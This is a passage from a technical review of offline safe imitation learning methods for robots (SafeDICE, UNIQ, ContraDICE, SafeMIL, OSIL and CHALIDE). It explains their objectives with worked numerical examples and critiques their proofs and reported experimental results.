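If the unsafe runs in the corridor all drive straight through the pit, taking the ledge makes the divergence infinite, but so does driving through the pit after backing up once at cell 2. The objective therefore doesn't distinguish between these two policies. Replacing the zeros in d_N with small numbers doesn't help much. An action that takes up 10% of the policy's time adds 1.15 to the divergence if we assume d_N is one in a million, and 1.84 if we assume one in a billion. We can't determine which is right from a handful of unsafe runs.

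Jang and colleagues also consider adding a term that pulls the policy toward the pool, but the divergence from d_N can still become infinite because the pool contains actions that the unsafe policy never takes.

Behavior cloning with a penalty on unsafe actions has the same flaw. To compare SafeDICE with DExperts, a language modeling method that combines a model of ordinary behavior with a model of bad behavior, Jang and colleagues trained a robot policy to raise the log probability of actions in the pool and lower that of actions in the unsafe runs. A log probability has no lower bound, so training can keep improving its objective by penalizing an action that the policy has already stopped taking. In their tests, this version violated the safety constraints about as often as plain cloning of the pool, and its behavior sometimes broke down completely.

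### Subtraction

Jang and colleagues instead rearrange the formula for the pool:

$$d_S = \frac{d_U - a\,d_N}{1-a} .$$

The learner then looks for a policy whose visitation distribution is close to the right-hand side. This turns avoidance back into imitation, where the divergence has a minimum. Once the policy has stopped taking an unsafe action, moving further from the unsafe behavior doesn't improve the objective.

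If *a* is right, subtraction also correctly handles behavior that safe and unsafe runs share. Both kinds of run go forward from cell 0, so d_N includes this step from both. Subtracting the unsafe runs' share leaves exactly the safe runs' share.

Not every distribution over state-action pairs belongs to a policy. A robot can't spend 10% of its time at cell 6 without ever having been in a neighboring cell. SafeDICE therefore requires the time spent in each state to match the arrivals there:

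$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a} T(s\mid \bar s,\bar a)\,d(\bar s,\bar a),$$

where p₀ gives the starting states and T the probabilities of moving between states. Each of these constraints gets a multiplier ν(*s*), which works like a value for the state. The learner also needs a reward for each pair:

$$r(s,a) = \log\frac{d_U(s,a) - a\,d_N(s,a)}{(1-a)\,d_U(s,a)} .$$

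The *a* that multiplies d_N is the unsafe share, not the action. The fraction is the probability that a pair from the pool is safe, divided by the pool's average. If *a* is 0.3, a pair that occurs only in safe behavior gets log(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36, a pair equally common in both kinds gets 0, and a pair that occurs only in unsafe behavior gets minus infinity.

For fixed ν, the best weight for a step in the pool has a simple formula:

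$$w(s,a) = \frac{d(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)} = \exp\big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s) - 1\big).$$

Substituting this back leaves a single convex minimization over ν. SafeDICE then runs behavior cloning on the pool, multiplying each step's loss by its weight. A purely unsafe step gets zero weight, whereas DWBC always gives such a step some weight because of the limits on its discriminator. The multipliers ν also let SafeDICE reduce the weight of an action that looks harmless but leads to a state with only unsafe ways out.

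The constraint would change nothing if the estimates were perfect, because d_S already belongs to a real policy, but it can help when they are inaccurate. On a simulated walking robot, safety got worse when Jang and colleagues removed the constraint, and also when they removed the labeled unsafe runs.

### Choosing how much to subtract

The unsafe share *a* is unknown, like the class prior in positive-unlabeled learning. Subtracting too little leaves unsafe behavior in the target. Subtracting too much makes some entries negative, and the logarithm is then undefined. SafeDICE subtracts as much as it can without this happening:

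$$\hat a = \min_{s,a}\frac{d_U(s,a)}{d_N(s,a)} .$$

A discriminator trained to distinguish the unsafe runs from the pool gives the ratio as 1/*c* − 1, where *c* is its output.

Let *m* be the smallest value of d_S/d_N. Dividing the formula for the pool by d_N shows that

$$\hat a = a + (1-a)\,m .$$

With perfect estimates, the rule never subtracts too little. It subtracts exactly the right amount if some action occurs in unsafe driving but never in safe driving, because *m* is then zero. Jang and colleagues argue that *m* should usually be close to zero because the two policies behave differently.

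For example, suppose there are three maneuvers: cruising, turning and braking hard. Safe drivers use them in the proportions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and unsafe drivers in the proportions (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). If 30% of the pool is unsafe, the pool's proportions are (0.45, 0.24, 0.31). Dividing by the unsafe proportions gives 4.5, 2.4 and 0.3875, so SafeDICE estimates that 38.75% of the pool is unsafe. Subtracting that much gives

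$$\hat d_S = \frac{(0.45,\,0.24,\,0.31) - 0.3875\,(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.8)}{0.6125} \approx (0.67,\,0.33,\,0).$$

Safe drivers brake hard 10% of the time, but the learner's target contains no hard braking. This happens because the rule always reduces at least one pair to zero, whether or not safe drivers use that pair. Removing an action that both groups share is one form of overbroad avoidance.

Jang and colleagues give a bound on the error, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between d_S and its estimate. According to the paper, the error is at most *m*/(1 + *m*). The proof contains a sign error, however. The normalizer 1 − â equals (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*), but the proof has 1 + *m* in place of 1 − *m*. The following correction isn't in the paper. With the right normalizer,

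$$\text{error} = \frac{m}{1-m}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(d_S,d_N) \le m,$$

where D_TV is the same half-sum for the safe and unsafe distributions. The inequality holds because d_S is at least *m* d_N everywhere, which keeps D_TV at or below 1 − *m*.

In the driving example, *m* is 0.125 and the error is 0.1, which is below the printed bound of 0.111. But suppose there are only two maneuvers, with safe proportions (0.9, 0.1) and unsafe proportions (0, 1). Then *m* and the error are both 0.1, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.091. The two bounds are nearly equal when *m* is small, so the paper's conclusion still holds. However, a small total error can still be serious if all of it affects braking.

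With real data, the estimate can also be too low, because it depends on the discriminator's most extreme output. If 30% of the pool is unsafe, the ideal discriminator's output peaks at 0.77, but if an overconfident network outputs 0.95 for just one step, the estimate falls to 0.053. The learner's target is then still 26% unsafe, hardly better than the pool. SafeDICE penalizes sharp jumps in the discriminator's output, which should make such overconfident outputs less likely.

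The labeled runs must also contain roughly the same mix of unsafe behaviors as the pool. Suppose half of the unsafe runs in the pool cut a corner and half run a red light, but 90% of the labeled ones cut a corner. If safe drivers do neither, the subtraction stops when the corner-cutting is gone, which leaves 89% of the red-light running. Jang and colleagues tested such a mismatch in a small grid world with two unsafe routes, and SafeDICE still avoided both. The formula doesn't guarantee this when the mismatch is large.

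### Five simulated tasks

For the main experiments, Jang and colleagues trained one policy to obey a safety constraint and another to ignore it, and recorded runs from both. In three tasks from a robot-control suite, the two policies earned almost the same reward, so reward alone couldn't separate them. The other two tasks came from Safety Gym, where a robot must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The pool held 5,000 runs for Cartpole and 2,000 for each of the other tasks. The number of labeled unsafe runs ranged from 10 for Walker to 80 for Cartpole.

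The table shows how often each learned policy violated its cost constraint. The method in the last row received the true reward and cost of every step.

| Method | Cartpole | Walker | Quadruped | Goal | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the pool | 48% | 22% | 38% | 38% | 49% |
| DExperts | 48% | 27% | 38% | 36% | 49% |
| Preferring the pool to the unsafe runs | 48% | 17% | 35% | 37% | 50% |
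| DWBC, adapted to unsafe labels | 47% | 11% | 34% | 31% | 47% |
| SafeDICE | 34% | 0% | 24% | 21% | 30% |
| COptiDICE, with true rewards and costs | 6% | 1% | 16% | 32% | 58% |

SafeDICE was the safest of the methods that had only unsafe labels, even though the researchers picked the best of eight settings for DWBC and DExperts. It lost almost no return, except in the Button task, where its return was 71 compared with 89 for cloning. The safe demonstrations for that task earned much less than the unsafe ones, so a learner that imitated the safe ones well would also earn less.

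Subtraction reduced the average cost on all five tasks, but usually left most of the excess over the safe demonstrations. On Walker, SafeDICE closed 87% of the gap in average cost between cloning the pool and the safe runs hidden in it. On the other four tasks, it closed only 26% to 37%. Part of the remaining excess in Cartpole was unavoidable because some random starting positions already violate the constraint.

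Jang and colleagues repeated the Walker experiment with 50, 20, 10 and 5 labeled unsafe runs. SafeDICE's lead over the other methods grew as the number of labels fell. The preference method did about as well as SafeDICE with many labels but was sensitive to their number. DWBC was less sensitive but consistently worse than SafeDICE, while DExperts did poorly even with many labels and often failed with few. In another Walker test, SafeDICE outperformed the other methods both when the pool held four times as many unsafe runs as safe ones and when the ratio was reversed.

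### A distance with a ceiling

SafeDICE imitates whatever remains after the subtraction, including any aimless or clumsy runs in the pool. *UNIQ* (2024) raises this objection and returns to the idea of moving away from the unsafe policy, but with a different measure of distance.

The learner chooses a policy π and a reward *r* together, so as to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_N}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{d}[r] - H(\pi) + \psi(r).$$

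The first two terms favor a reward that is low for unsafe behavior and high for the policy's own behavior. H is the policy's entropy, and ψ penalizes extreme rewards.

The penalty can keep the distance finite. Suppose ψ is half the sum of the squared rewards. For a given policy, the best reward for each pair is then *d* − d_N, and apart from the entropy, the learner maximizes half the sum of the squared differences between *d* and d_N. That quantity can never exceed 1. A robot that spends 1% of its time backing up at cell 2 gains only 0.00005 from doing so, whereas under the KL divergence the gain would be infinite.

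In GAIL, the discriminator and the policy have opposing objectives, which can make training unstable. In *UNIQ*, the reward and the policy reduce the same loss, so the paper describes the problem as cooperative. But *UNIQ* also uses a squared distance, which caused the false peaks in IRLF, and it acknowledges that its final objective is neither convex nor concave.

Four steps make the objective practical:

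1. The best policy for a given action-value function Q takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), so the program only has to learn Q.
2. Q determines the reward, so the program can search for a Q that gives unsafe steps low rewards and starting states high values.
3. The few unsafe runs would give a noisy average. The program therefore averages over the pool and weights each step by d_N/d_U, which it estimates with discriminators.
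4. The final policy comes from cloning the pool with weights exp(Q − V), where V is the value of the state. This keeps the robot close to actions that somebody has recorded.

When the researchers skipped the last step and took the policy straight from Q, its performance fluctuated much more during training.

The theory requires a convex penalty that never decreases as the reward rises, but the paper's algorithm uses *t* − *t*², which is concave. Minimizing this penalty would make *t* as extreme as possible, so the sign is presumably a mistake. Even an ordinary square would increase with the reward only when the reward is positive.

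*UNIQ* reports tests on four Safety Gym tasks, each with three pools of runs. Each pool had 1,600 unsafe runs and either 1,600, 400 or 100 safe ones. The table shows return and then cost for the pool with 400 safe runs, next to the results of a policy cloned from safe runs alone.

| Task | Cost limit | SafeDICE | UNIQ | Cloning safe runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 25 | 27.0 / 46.8 | 23.4 / 27.1 | 25.9 / 26.0 |
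| Car robot, goals | 25 | 33.5 / 50.5 | 27.9 / 31.0 | 26.2 / 23.6 |
| Point robot, buttons | 25 | 28.8 / 114.6 | 10.3 / 19.1 | 16.4 / 29.1 |
| Car robot, buttons | 50 | 21.4 / 198.1 | 5.1 / 65.8 | 4.4 / 56.7 |

UNIQ had the lowest cost of the six methods that learned from the pool in all 12 combinations of task and pool. Its average cost was within the limit in five of them, and no other method met the limit in any. SafeDICE did little better than cloning the pool in most of these tests, although a rival team ran them. The same team also obtained the original SafeDICE data, and UNIQ had a lower cost on that data too.

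In those five combinations, UNIQ had a lower cost than the policy cloned from safe runs alone. This suggests that unsafe demonstrations can teach a robot something that safe ones don't. But UNIQ's return was also lower each time, sometimes by almost half, and a robot that does less has fewer accidents. Dividing cost by return crudely adjusts for this, and by that measure UNIQ did better than safe cloning in only two of the five.

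*UNIQ* also claims that, in theory, the quality of the pool does not affect its training outcome. In practice, the pool matters a great deal, because the cloning step can only copy recorded safe behavior. For the car robot with goals, the cost rose from 15.4 with 1,600 safe runs in the pool to 53.1 with 100. With no pool at all, the method failed to learn a correct policy.

The number of labeled unsafe runs mattered less in two tasks where a simulated robot had to stay below a speed limit. With one labeled unsafe run, UNIQ's cost was 0.0 for a running robot and 16.9 for a four-legged one, both within the cost limit of 25. SafeDICE's costs were 576 and 507. Using ten labeled runs barely changed UNIQ's results. One was probably enough because excessive speed is easy to recognize and the unsafe policy broke the speed limit most of the time. In the Safety Gym tasks, where hazards move between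 runs, more labels reduced the cost.

An undesirable run may contain good actions, which *UNIQ* lists as a limitation. OSIL and SafeMIL try to address this by looking for the unsafe steps within a run.

### Attraction minus repulsion

A learner that also has an expert demonstration can move toward the expert and away from the bad runs at the same time. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) proposes a method called ContraDICE, which minimizes

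$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_G) - b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_B),$$

where d_G is the visitation distribution of the good policy, d_B is that of the bad policy, and *b* sets the strength of the repulsion. The difference between two convex functions can have many false minima. Here, writing out the logarithms gives

$$(1-b)\sum d\log d \;+\; \sum d\,\big(b\log d_B - \log d_G\big).$$

The second sum is linear in *d*, and the first is convex if *b* is at most 1, so the whole objective is convex as long as the attraction is at least as strong as the repulsion. At *b* = 1, the first sum disappears, and the learner maximizes log(d_G/d_B) as a reward.

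A convex objective can still be infinite. If the good policy takes an action that the bad policy never takes, the objective is minus infinity for any policy that takes that action. The formula therefore works only if the bad policy takes every action at least occasionally. In practice, classifiers estimate the ratios between the distributions, and their estimates are normally finite.

Repulsion also distorts the target in a way that correct subtraction doesn't. If we ignore the constraint that *d* must belong to a real policy, the solution is

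$$d \;\propto\; \left(\frac{d_G}{d_B^{\,b}}\right)^{1/(1-b)} .$$

For the same three maneuvers, with safe driving at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), unsafe driving at (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and *b* = 0.5, the result is about (0.80, 0.20, 0.003). Hard braking almost vanishes, and cruising becomes more common than in either group. A learner that knew d_G exactly would do better to set *b* to zero and copy it. Repulsion can help only if the learner has too few good demonstrations to know d_G, or if the good demonstrator could be better.

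ContraDICE trains one classifier to compare the good run with the available data and another to do the same for the bad runs. Their outputs give each step the score

$$\Psi = \log\frac{d_G}{d_U} - b\log\frac{d_B}{d_U},$$

where d_U now covers the pool and the good run together. The program learns action values from these scores and clones the data with weights that depend on those values. The exact objective contains an exponential that can explode during training, so the paper replaces part of it with a straight-line lower bound. Clipping the exponential instead prevented crashes but reduced performance, and some tasks then failed.

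A factor of exp(Ψ/(1 − *b*)) remains, which makes values of *b* close to 1 risky. For a step with Ψ = 2, the factor is about 150 when *b* is 0.6 and about 490 million when *b* is 0.9. The main experiments used values between 0.2 and 0.8. A modified version that allowed *b* to be 1 or more didn't perform well.

### The same recordings, with and without the label "bad"

*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* compares its method with and without bad demonstrations on 18 datasets. The learner always had one expert run and a large pool of poor runs with a few expert runs hidden among them. When bad demonstrations were included, it also had 10 labeled bad runs for the walking and running robots, or 25 for the robot hand and the kitchen tasks. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert about 100.

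| Tasks | Datasets | Without bad labels | With bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots | 8 | 85 | 100 |
| Robot hand | 8 | 84 | 99 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 33 | 51 |
| All | 18 | 78.8 | 94.1 |

The labeled bad runs came from the same poor data that made up most of the pool. Both versions therefore had the same recordings, but the second also had labels marking 10 or 25 of them as bad. The labeled runs could not have helped by adding coverage.

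The gains varied widely, from 0.3 points on a door-opening dataset where the learner was already close to the expert to 57.6 points on a dataset where the hand had to move a ball. The median gain was 9.1 points, and five datasets accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. Many of the smaller gains are within the variation between evaluations, but all 18 were positive.

That consistency is weaker evidence than it seems if the researchers chose *b* using the same scores. They used different values for different datasets, and setting *b* to zero gives the version without bad labels. Picking the best of several values would then produce a gain on most datasets even if the labels were useless, though probably not a gain of 57.6 points.

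In tests that varied the number of labeled bad runs, ContraDICE performed well with one and reached its best performance with about ten.

"Bad" in these experiments means unskilled, not unsafe. The bad runs came from random or half-trained policies, or from other data worse than the expert's, and the researchers measured task performance but not safety. Avoiding unskilled runs, which differ from expert runs in almost everything, improves the score. But an unsafe run may differ from an expert run only in one shortcut, and avoiding it may lower the score. The 15-point gain therefore doesn't show how well ContraDICE would keep a robot out of the pit.

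SafeDICE averaged only 19.5 in the same table, but it didn't receive the expert run, so its score isn't a fair measure of subtraction. The version of DWBC with separate discriminators for good and bad behavior had all three kinds of data, yet it averaged 9.2, below the 26.4 for cloning the pool.

When the researchers gave the version without bad labels more expert runs, it reached its best performance with three to five, while the full method used one expert run and ten bad ones. They estimate that two to five bad runs help about as much as one good run. If an expert can easily record a few more runs, the bad labels may be unnecessary for tasks like these. The labels are more useful when good runs are hard to get and the pool has so many poor runs that almost any run picked from it can serve as a bad example.

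## Finding the unsafe steps within a trajectory

People usually mark a whole run as unsafe, but a learner has to identify which steps to avoid. Suppose a car runs a red light during three steps of a 100-step drive. A learner that treats every step as unsafe mislabels the other 97.

If the learner spreads a cost of 1 evenly over the 100 steps of the drive through the red light, each step gets a cost of 0.01. The ordinary steps look like those in other drives, so the learner assigns the same cost to similar steps in safe drives. A safe drive of 200 steps then has a total cost of 2, compared with 1 for the drive through the red light, so the learner prefers a short dangerous drive to a long safe one.

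Safe drives help rule out ordinary steps as unsafe, since a step that also appears in a safe drive can be ruled out. If each of the 97 ordinary steps has a 30% chance of appearing in any given safe drive, about 2.7 of them remain on average after ten safe drives, and fewer than 0.1 after twenty. But this requires drives that someone knows to be safe. An unlabeled pool also contains unsafe drives, and a step can't be ruled out because it appears in one of those.

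### Bags of drives

*Multiple-instance learning* trains a classifier on labels for groups of examples, called bags. A bag is positive if at least one example in it is positive, and negative otherwise. The obvious application here is to treat a drive as a bag of steps, with "unsafe" as the positive class.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) applies the same idea to whole runs instead of single steps. A bag is positive if it contains at least one *safe* run. As in SafeDICE, the learner has a few labeled unsafe runs and an unlabeled pool. It fills one bag with K unsafe runs and another with K runs from the pool. If a share α of the pool is safe, the second bag contains a safe run with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K, which is 99.9% when α is 5% and K is 128.

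These bags don't identify any steps by themselves. The step costs come from the way SafeMIL scores a bag. A network gives each state-action pair a cost ĉ between 0 and 1, and the score is the average total cost of the runs in the bag:

$$S(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

Training then minimizes

$$-\log\frac{e^{S(B_N)}}{e^{S(B_N)}+e^{S(B_U)}},$$

which falls as the score of the unsafe bag B_N rises above that of the pool bag B_U.

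Suppose half of the drives in the pool run the red light. Ordinary steps make up 97% of the steps in unsafe drives and 98.5% of those in the pool. Raising their cost would raise the pool's score more than the unsafe drives' score, so training lowers their cost. Running the light makes up 3% of the steps in unsafe drives and 1.5% of those in the pool, so training raises its cost. Comparing the two sets avoids blaming every step in an unsafe drive equally, and nobody has to label individual steps. However, it also gives a cost to anything else that is more common in unsafe drives than in the pool, such as speeding up toward an amber light.

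SafeMIL's theorem states that the unsafe bag has the higher score with the same probability of 1 − (1 − α)^K, assuming that unsafe runs have similar costs, but the formula requires equal costs. If safe runs cost 10 and unsafe runs cost 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 30, the probability in the example above is about 86%, not 99.9%. The average difference still has the right sign, and training depends mainly on that.

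To save computation, the program fills its bags with segments of 5 or 10 steps instead of full runs. Only 7 of the 96 five-step segments in the example drive include part of the violation, so most comparisons between single segments would involve no violation. With 128 segments in each bag and half the pool unsafe, the unsafe bag contains more segments that include part of a violation about 87% of the time. In tests with a simulated swimming robot, larger bags improved safety up to a point. In a task where a robot moves between goals, bags of 1 and 8 segments gave marginally safer results.

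SafeMIL trains its final policy by cloning the pool, with each run weighted by exp(−total cost/β). It estimates the cost of each step but uses the total to reduce the weight of the whole run. Suppose ordinary steps cost 0.02, violating steps cost 0.9, and β is 0.5, as in the experiments. If we ignore discounting, every step of the drive through the red light, including the 97 good ones, gets about 1/200 of the weight it would get in a safe drive. If half the drives in the pool run the light, the cloned policy runs it about 0.5% of the time.

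Weighting each step by 1 − ĉ would keep the good steps, but the policy would run the light 9% of the time. Burnwal and colleagues compared the two weightings on two tasks and found similar costs and returns.

### SafeMIL on six tasks

SafeMIL was tested on three tasks where a robot should move as fast as possible within a speed limit, and three where it moves around hazards. The learner had 50 labeled unsafe runs and a pool of 200. All the runs had high returns. The unsafe runs came from the quarter of the dataset with the most safety violations and the safe runs from the quarter with the fewest, which made them easier to separate than they would be in practice.

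The longer preprint, *SafeMIL* (2025), gives the averages over five random seeds. The first number in the table is the return, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and COptiDICE, which received the true rewards and costs, scores 1. The second number is the cost minus COptiDICE's cost. T-REX learns a reward by ranking runs, here by ranking the pool above the unsafe runs.

| Task | Cloning the pool | T-REX | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
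|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, speed limit | 0.97 / 14.7 | 0.96 / 9.3 | 0.97 / 6.9 | 0.99 / 1.2 |
| Swimming robot, speed limit | 0.87 / 89.8 | 0.80 / 60.4 | 0.88 / 142.6 | 0.87 / 10.2 |
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 1.00 / 38.5 | 0.99 / 25.7 | 1.01 / 41.0 | 0.95 / 0.9 |
| Circling | 1.08 / 83.4 | 0.88 / 4.8 | 1.04 / 65.4 | 0.94 / 39.2 |
| Goals | 1.70 / 10.3 | 1.59 / 11.0 | 1.75 / 11.1 | 1.46 / 5.6 |
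| Buttons | 1.02 / −10.7 | 0.90 / −15.1 | 1.08 / −11.1 | 0.95 / −10.3 |

SafeMIL was much safer on the speed tasks and lost little return. It also had the lowest cost on the goal task, but its return was lower. T-REX was far safer at circling. On the button task, an adapted version of DWBC had both the highest return (1.14) and the lowest cost (−15.4).

The paper's headline claim is that SafeMIL did 3.7 times better than the best baseline. This is the median of six cost ratios, which range from 0.12 for circling to 29.88 for the four-legged robot. The ratios compare only the costs above COptiDICE's, so they can become very large when a method's cost is close to COptiDICE's. If COptiDICE had a cost of 20 with the four-legged robot, the ratio of the full costs would be about 2.2. For the buttons, the paper's ratio has no clear meaning because every method had a lower cost than COptiDICE.

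### Learning a cost that looks ahead

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, allow the pool to contain runs at every level of cost, provided that most have high returns. The program first trains an encoder that turns each state-action pair into a vector *z* of length 1. It treats steps from the same short segment as similar and all other steps in the batch as different. For two steps *t* and *t′* from one segment, the *contrastive loss* is

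$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_t\cdot z_{t'}/\eta)}{\sum_k \exp(z_t\cdot z_k/\eta)} .$$

A small η makes the comparison strict. At OSIL's value of 0.1, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 counts 55 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.5.

A linear layer then turns each vector into a cost between 0 and 1. A pairwise loss, with the same logistic form as SafeMIL's, pushes the total cost of each unsafe segment above that of a segment from the pool. Some of these comparisons are wrong because some runs in the pool are very unsafe, but the labeled runs have higher costs on average. Since neighboring steps get similar vectors, some of the cost of running the red light probably spreads to the steps just before and after. This makes the location less precise, though it may also help the learner detect the approach to the light.

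Next, the program learns a *cost value* Q(s,a), the total future cost of taking an action and then following the policy. It trains Q to match the immediate cost plus the discounted cost value at the next step. Suppose the car accelerates when it is too late to stop. The violation begins five steps later and has a cost of 1 per step for three steps. With γ at 0.99, accelerating has a cost value of about 2.8, even if the immediate cost is zero. SafeMIL has no comparable way to trace a cost back to an earlier decision.

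Finally, OSIL looks for a policy that imitates the pool while keeping the expected cost value below a limit *b*. In practice, it minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a\mid s)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s,\pi(s))].$$

The penalty α grows when the policy's actions have a higher learned cost than the recorded ones. If the cost is higher by 2, α is 7.4 times its base value, and if it is lower by 2, α is 0.14 times that value. But *b* doesn't appear in this loss or in the rule for α, and the learned costs have no fixed unit for setting a real safety limit. The algorithm therefore balances lower cost against imitation instead of enforcing a limit.

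### What the average divergence gives up

OSIL has no reward labels, so it relies on the pool's high returns. Let J be a policy's expected return and π_U the policy that produced the pool. The paper proves that

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_U) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_U(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)} ,$$

where ε is the largest difference between the value of an action and the value of its state under the new policy.

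The proof follows the pool policy's runs and adds up how much better that policy's actions are than the new policy's. In each state, this advantage is at most 2ε times the smallest possible probability that the two policies choose different actions. The square root of the KL divergence bounds that probability, and the discounted sum gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose half of the drivers in the pool run the red light and the new policy does so 1% of the time. The divergence at the light is 1.61. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound allows the return to fall by 254. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. A limit on the maximum divergence therefore restricts the change that safety requires.

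OSIL minimizes the average divergence over the pool's states instead. If the decision at the light takes up 1% of the steps and the policies agree everywhere else, the average is only 0.016. The average can therefore be small even when the divergence in a rare state is large. Burnwal and colleagues consider this acceptable because the robot seldom reaches such states, but they warn that the policy may behave unpredictably where the pool has poor coverage. A rare state, such as a child stepping into the road, may matter most for safety.

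Using the average divergence instead of the maximum weakens the guarantee on expected return less than the paper suggests. The proof first bounds the loss by an average over the states that the pool policy visits, then replaces this average with the maximum. Without that replacement, the same formula holds with the average divergence, if we discount later visits as usual. In the example, this reduces the permitted loss from 254 to about 25. OSIL therefore keeps a guarantee on return, apart from errors in estimating the average, but has no guarantee for individual states.

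### How well OSIL recovers the cost

The experiments used the same six tasks, with five random seeds and 50 labeled unsafe runs for each. OSIL generally had lower costs than cloning, SafeDICE, adapted DWBC and a preference method, while keeping returns high. SafeDICE did about as well as cloning on most tasks. For the two-legged robot, most of the baselines also learned low-cost behavior.

The paper plots the cost for each task and reports that OSIL outperformed the best baseline by "nearly 2.8x" overall. This figure appears to compare normalized costs averaged over all six tasks, where 0 is the cost of a method that received the true rewards and costs and 1 is the maximum cost, so it doesn't mean 2.8 times fewer violations. For example, if 0 corresponded to a cost of 20 and 1 to a cost of 220, normalized costs of 0.10 and 0.28 would be actual costs of 40 and 76, a ratio of 1.9.

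OSIL's costs were higher overall without the contrastive loss, though not for the swimming robot. On the circling task, OSIL did worse with fewer labeled runs but outperformed the baselines even with five. It also outperformed them when 20% of the labeled runs were drawn at random from the pool.

A more direct test of the learned cost replaced it with the true cost. This made almost no difference on the speed tasks but improved results on the circling tasks. On the goal and button tasks, OSIL earned more reward with the true cost, so the learned cost had made the robot too cautious.

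For whole runs, the predicted costs matched the true costs well on three tasks and partly on the others. But accurate totals don't show that the model assigned cost to the right steps. A model that gives each step of the example drive a cost of 0.03 gets the total of 3 exactly right without distinguishing unsafe steps from safe ones.

OSIL also depends on its labeled runs being unsafe but otherwise successful. With labeled runs that had high costs and low returns, neither OSIL nor any baseline learned a safe policy on the two tasks tested. A robot can get a low return by standing still, circling or heading the wrong way, and 50 runs may not cover all these behaviors. OSIL is therefore a poor fit for runs that fail at the task.

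### Where a failed run leaves the successful strategy

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) describes CHALIDE, a method that groups behavior into strategies and uses changes in these groupings to detect where a failed run departs from success. It penalizes imitation only at those points, with time-dependent weights, so the rest of the failed run can still serve as a good example. It also constrains the order of the rewards for different strategies.

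In the drive, the strategies might be cruising, slowing for a light, and waiting. Suppose successful drivers start to slow at step 61, but the failed driver keeps cruising and enters the junction at step 66. CHALIDE would ideally penalize step 61, when the car could still stop. But a harmless detour also departs from the usual strategy, so the method needs successful runs that cover the acceptable alternatives.

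The dissertation's experiments test a related method, CCHAL, so they don't show how well CHALIDE works. CCHAL treats a run's quality score as the average of unknown scores for its steps, and assumes that similar steps have similar scores. For example, suppose safe drives score 0.8, and drives through the red light score 0.2 and have violations in 3% of their steps. If all ordinary steps are alike, each must score 0.8, and each violating step must score (0.2 − 0.97 × 0.8)/0.03 = −19.2. CCHAL's statistical model makes such values less extreme. CCHAL also gives more weight to states where successful and failed runs take different actions, and learns a reward that ranks successful runs above failed ones.

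Islam tested how well CCHAL predicted the decisions recorded in a tutoring system and in three sets of hospital records, where the aim was to prevent septic shock. The table gives the Jaccard score, which measures the overlap between predicted and actual choices. THEMES is an earlier method that does not assign credit to individual steps.

| Data | THEMES | CCHAL, same quality score for every step | CCHAL |
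|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 0.744 | 0.558 | 0.794 |
| Christiana Care | 0.517 | 0.467 | 0.605 |
| MIMIC-III intensive care | 0.883 | 0.766 | 0.890 |
| Tutoring | 0.617 | 0.630 | 0.633 |

Step-level credit may help less with hospital records than the large gap between the two CCHAL columns suggests. The version without it also did much worse than THEMES, which doesn't have it either, so some of the drop may come from removing one part of a system whose parts depend on each other. CCHAL's lead over THEMES is a more cautious estimate of the benefit, though it reflects all of CCHAL's additions together. These results also measure how well the methods predict clinicians' decisions, not whether they prevent harm.

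### A hundred small steps over the limit

The three methods assume different things about the data and about how runs go wrong.

| Method | The data | The violation |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMIL | The pool contains safe runs, and unsafe runs have similar costs | Step costs add up to the cost of a run |
| OSIL | The pool has high returns and costs less on average than the labeled runs | Step costs add up, and steps close in time are similar |
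| CHALIDE | Successful runs show which strategies are acceptable | The failure begins at recognizable points |

Gradual speeding tests these assumptions. Suppose a driver starts at the limit of 50 km/h and presses the pedal slightly 100 times, gaining 0.3 km/h each time. The car ends at 80 km/h, although no single press causes the violation. A careful driver makes the same small press half the time and eases off the other half, which keeps the car near 50.

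If the recorded state includes the car's speed, the problem is easy, because the learner can attach a cost to every state above 50 km/h. The state includes speed in the benchmark's speed tasks, which may explain why SafeMIL did best on them. OSIL's cost value can also be high for pressing the pedal at 49 km/h, because doing so takes the car above 50.

If the state leaves out the speed, a press looks the same in the careful drive and the speeding drive. Treating each drive as an unordered collection of steps then leads to a contradiction, because the press counts as safe if it appears in the careful drive, and no other step can explain why the speeding drive is unsafe.

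Additive costs avoid the contradiction, because the speeding drive contains twice as many presses. Suppose SafeMIL gives each press a cost of 0.1 and easing off a cost of zero. If the pool has equal numbers of both drives, 75% of its actions are presses. Weighting individual steps only reduces this to 73%, so the cloned policy still gains about 14 km/h every 100 steps, compared with 15 without weighting. For this kind of violation, using the label on the whole run to weight whole runs works much better than searching for the bad step. The speeding drive has a total cost of 10 and the careful one 5, so with β at 0.5 the careful drive gets about 22,000 times as much weight. The policy then presses about half the time and stays near 50 km/h.

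CHALIDE has more difficulty because the speeding drive departs gradually from the careful one. If its detector reacts only to a gap of 10 km/h, it first reacts at about step 34. A penalty there misses the earlier presses, which put the car over the limit. If the state doesn't include the speed, OSIL's cost value can't distinguish a press at 50 km/h from one at 80.

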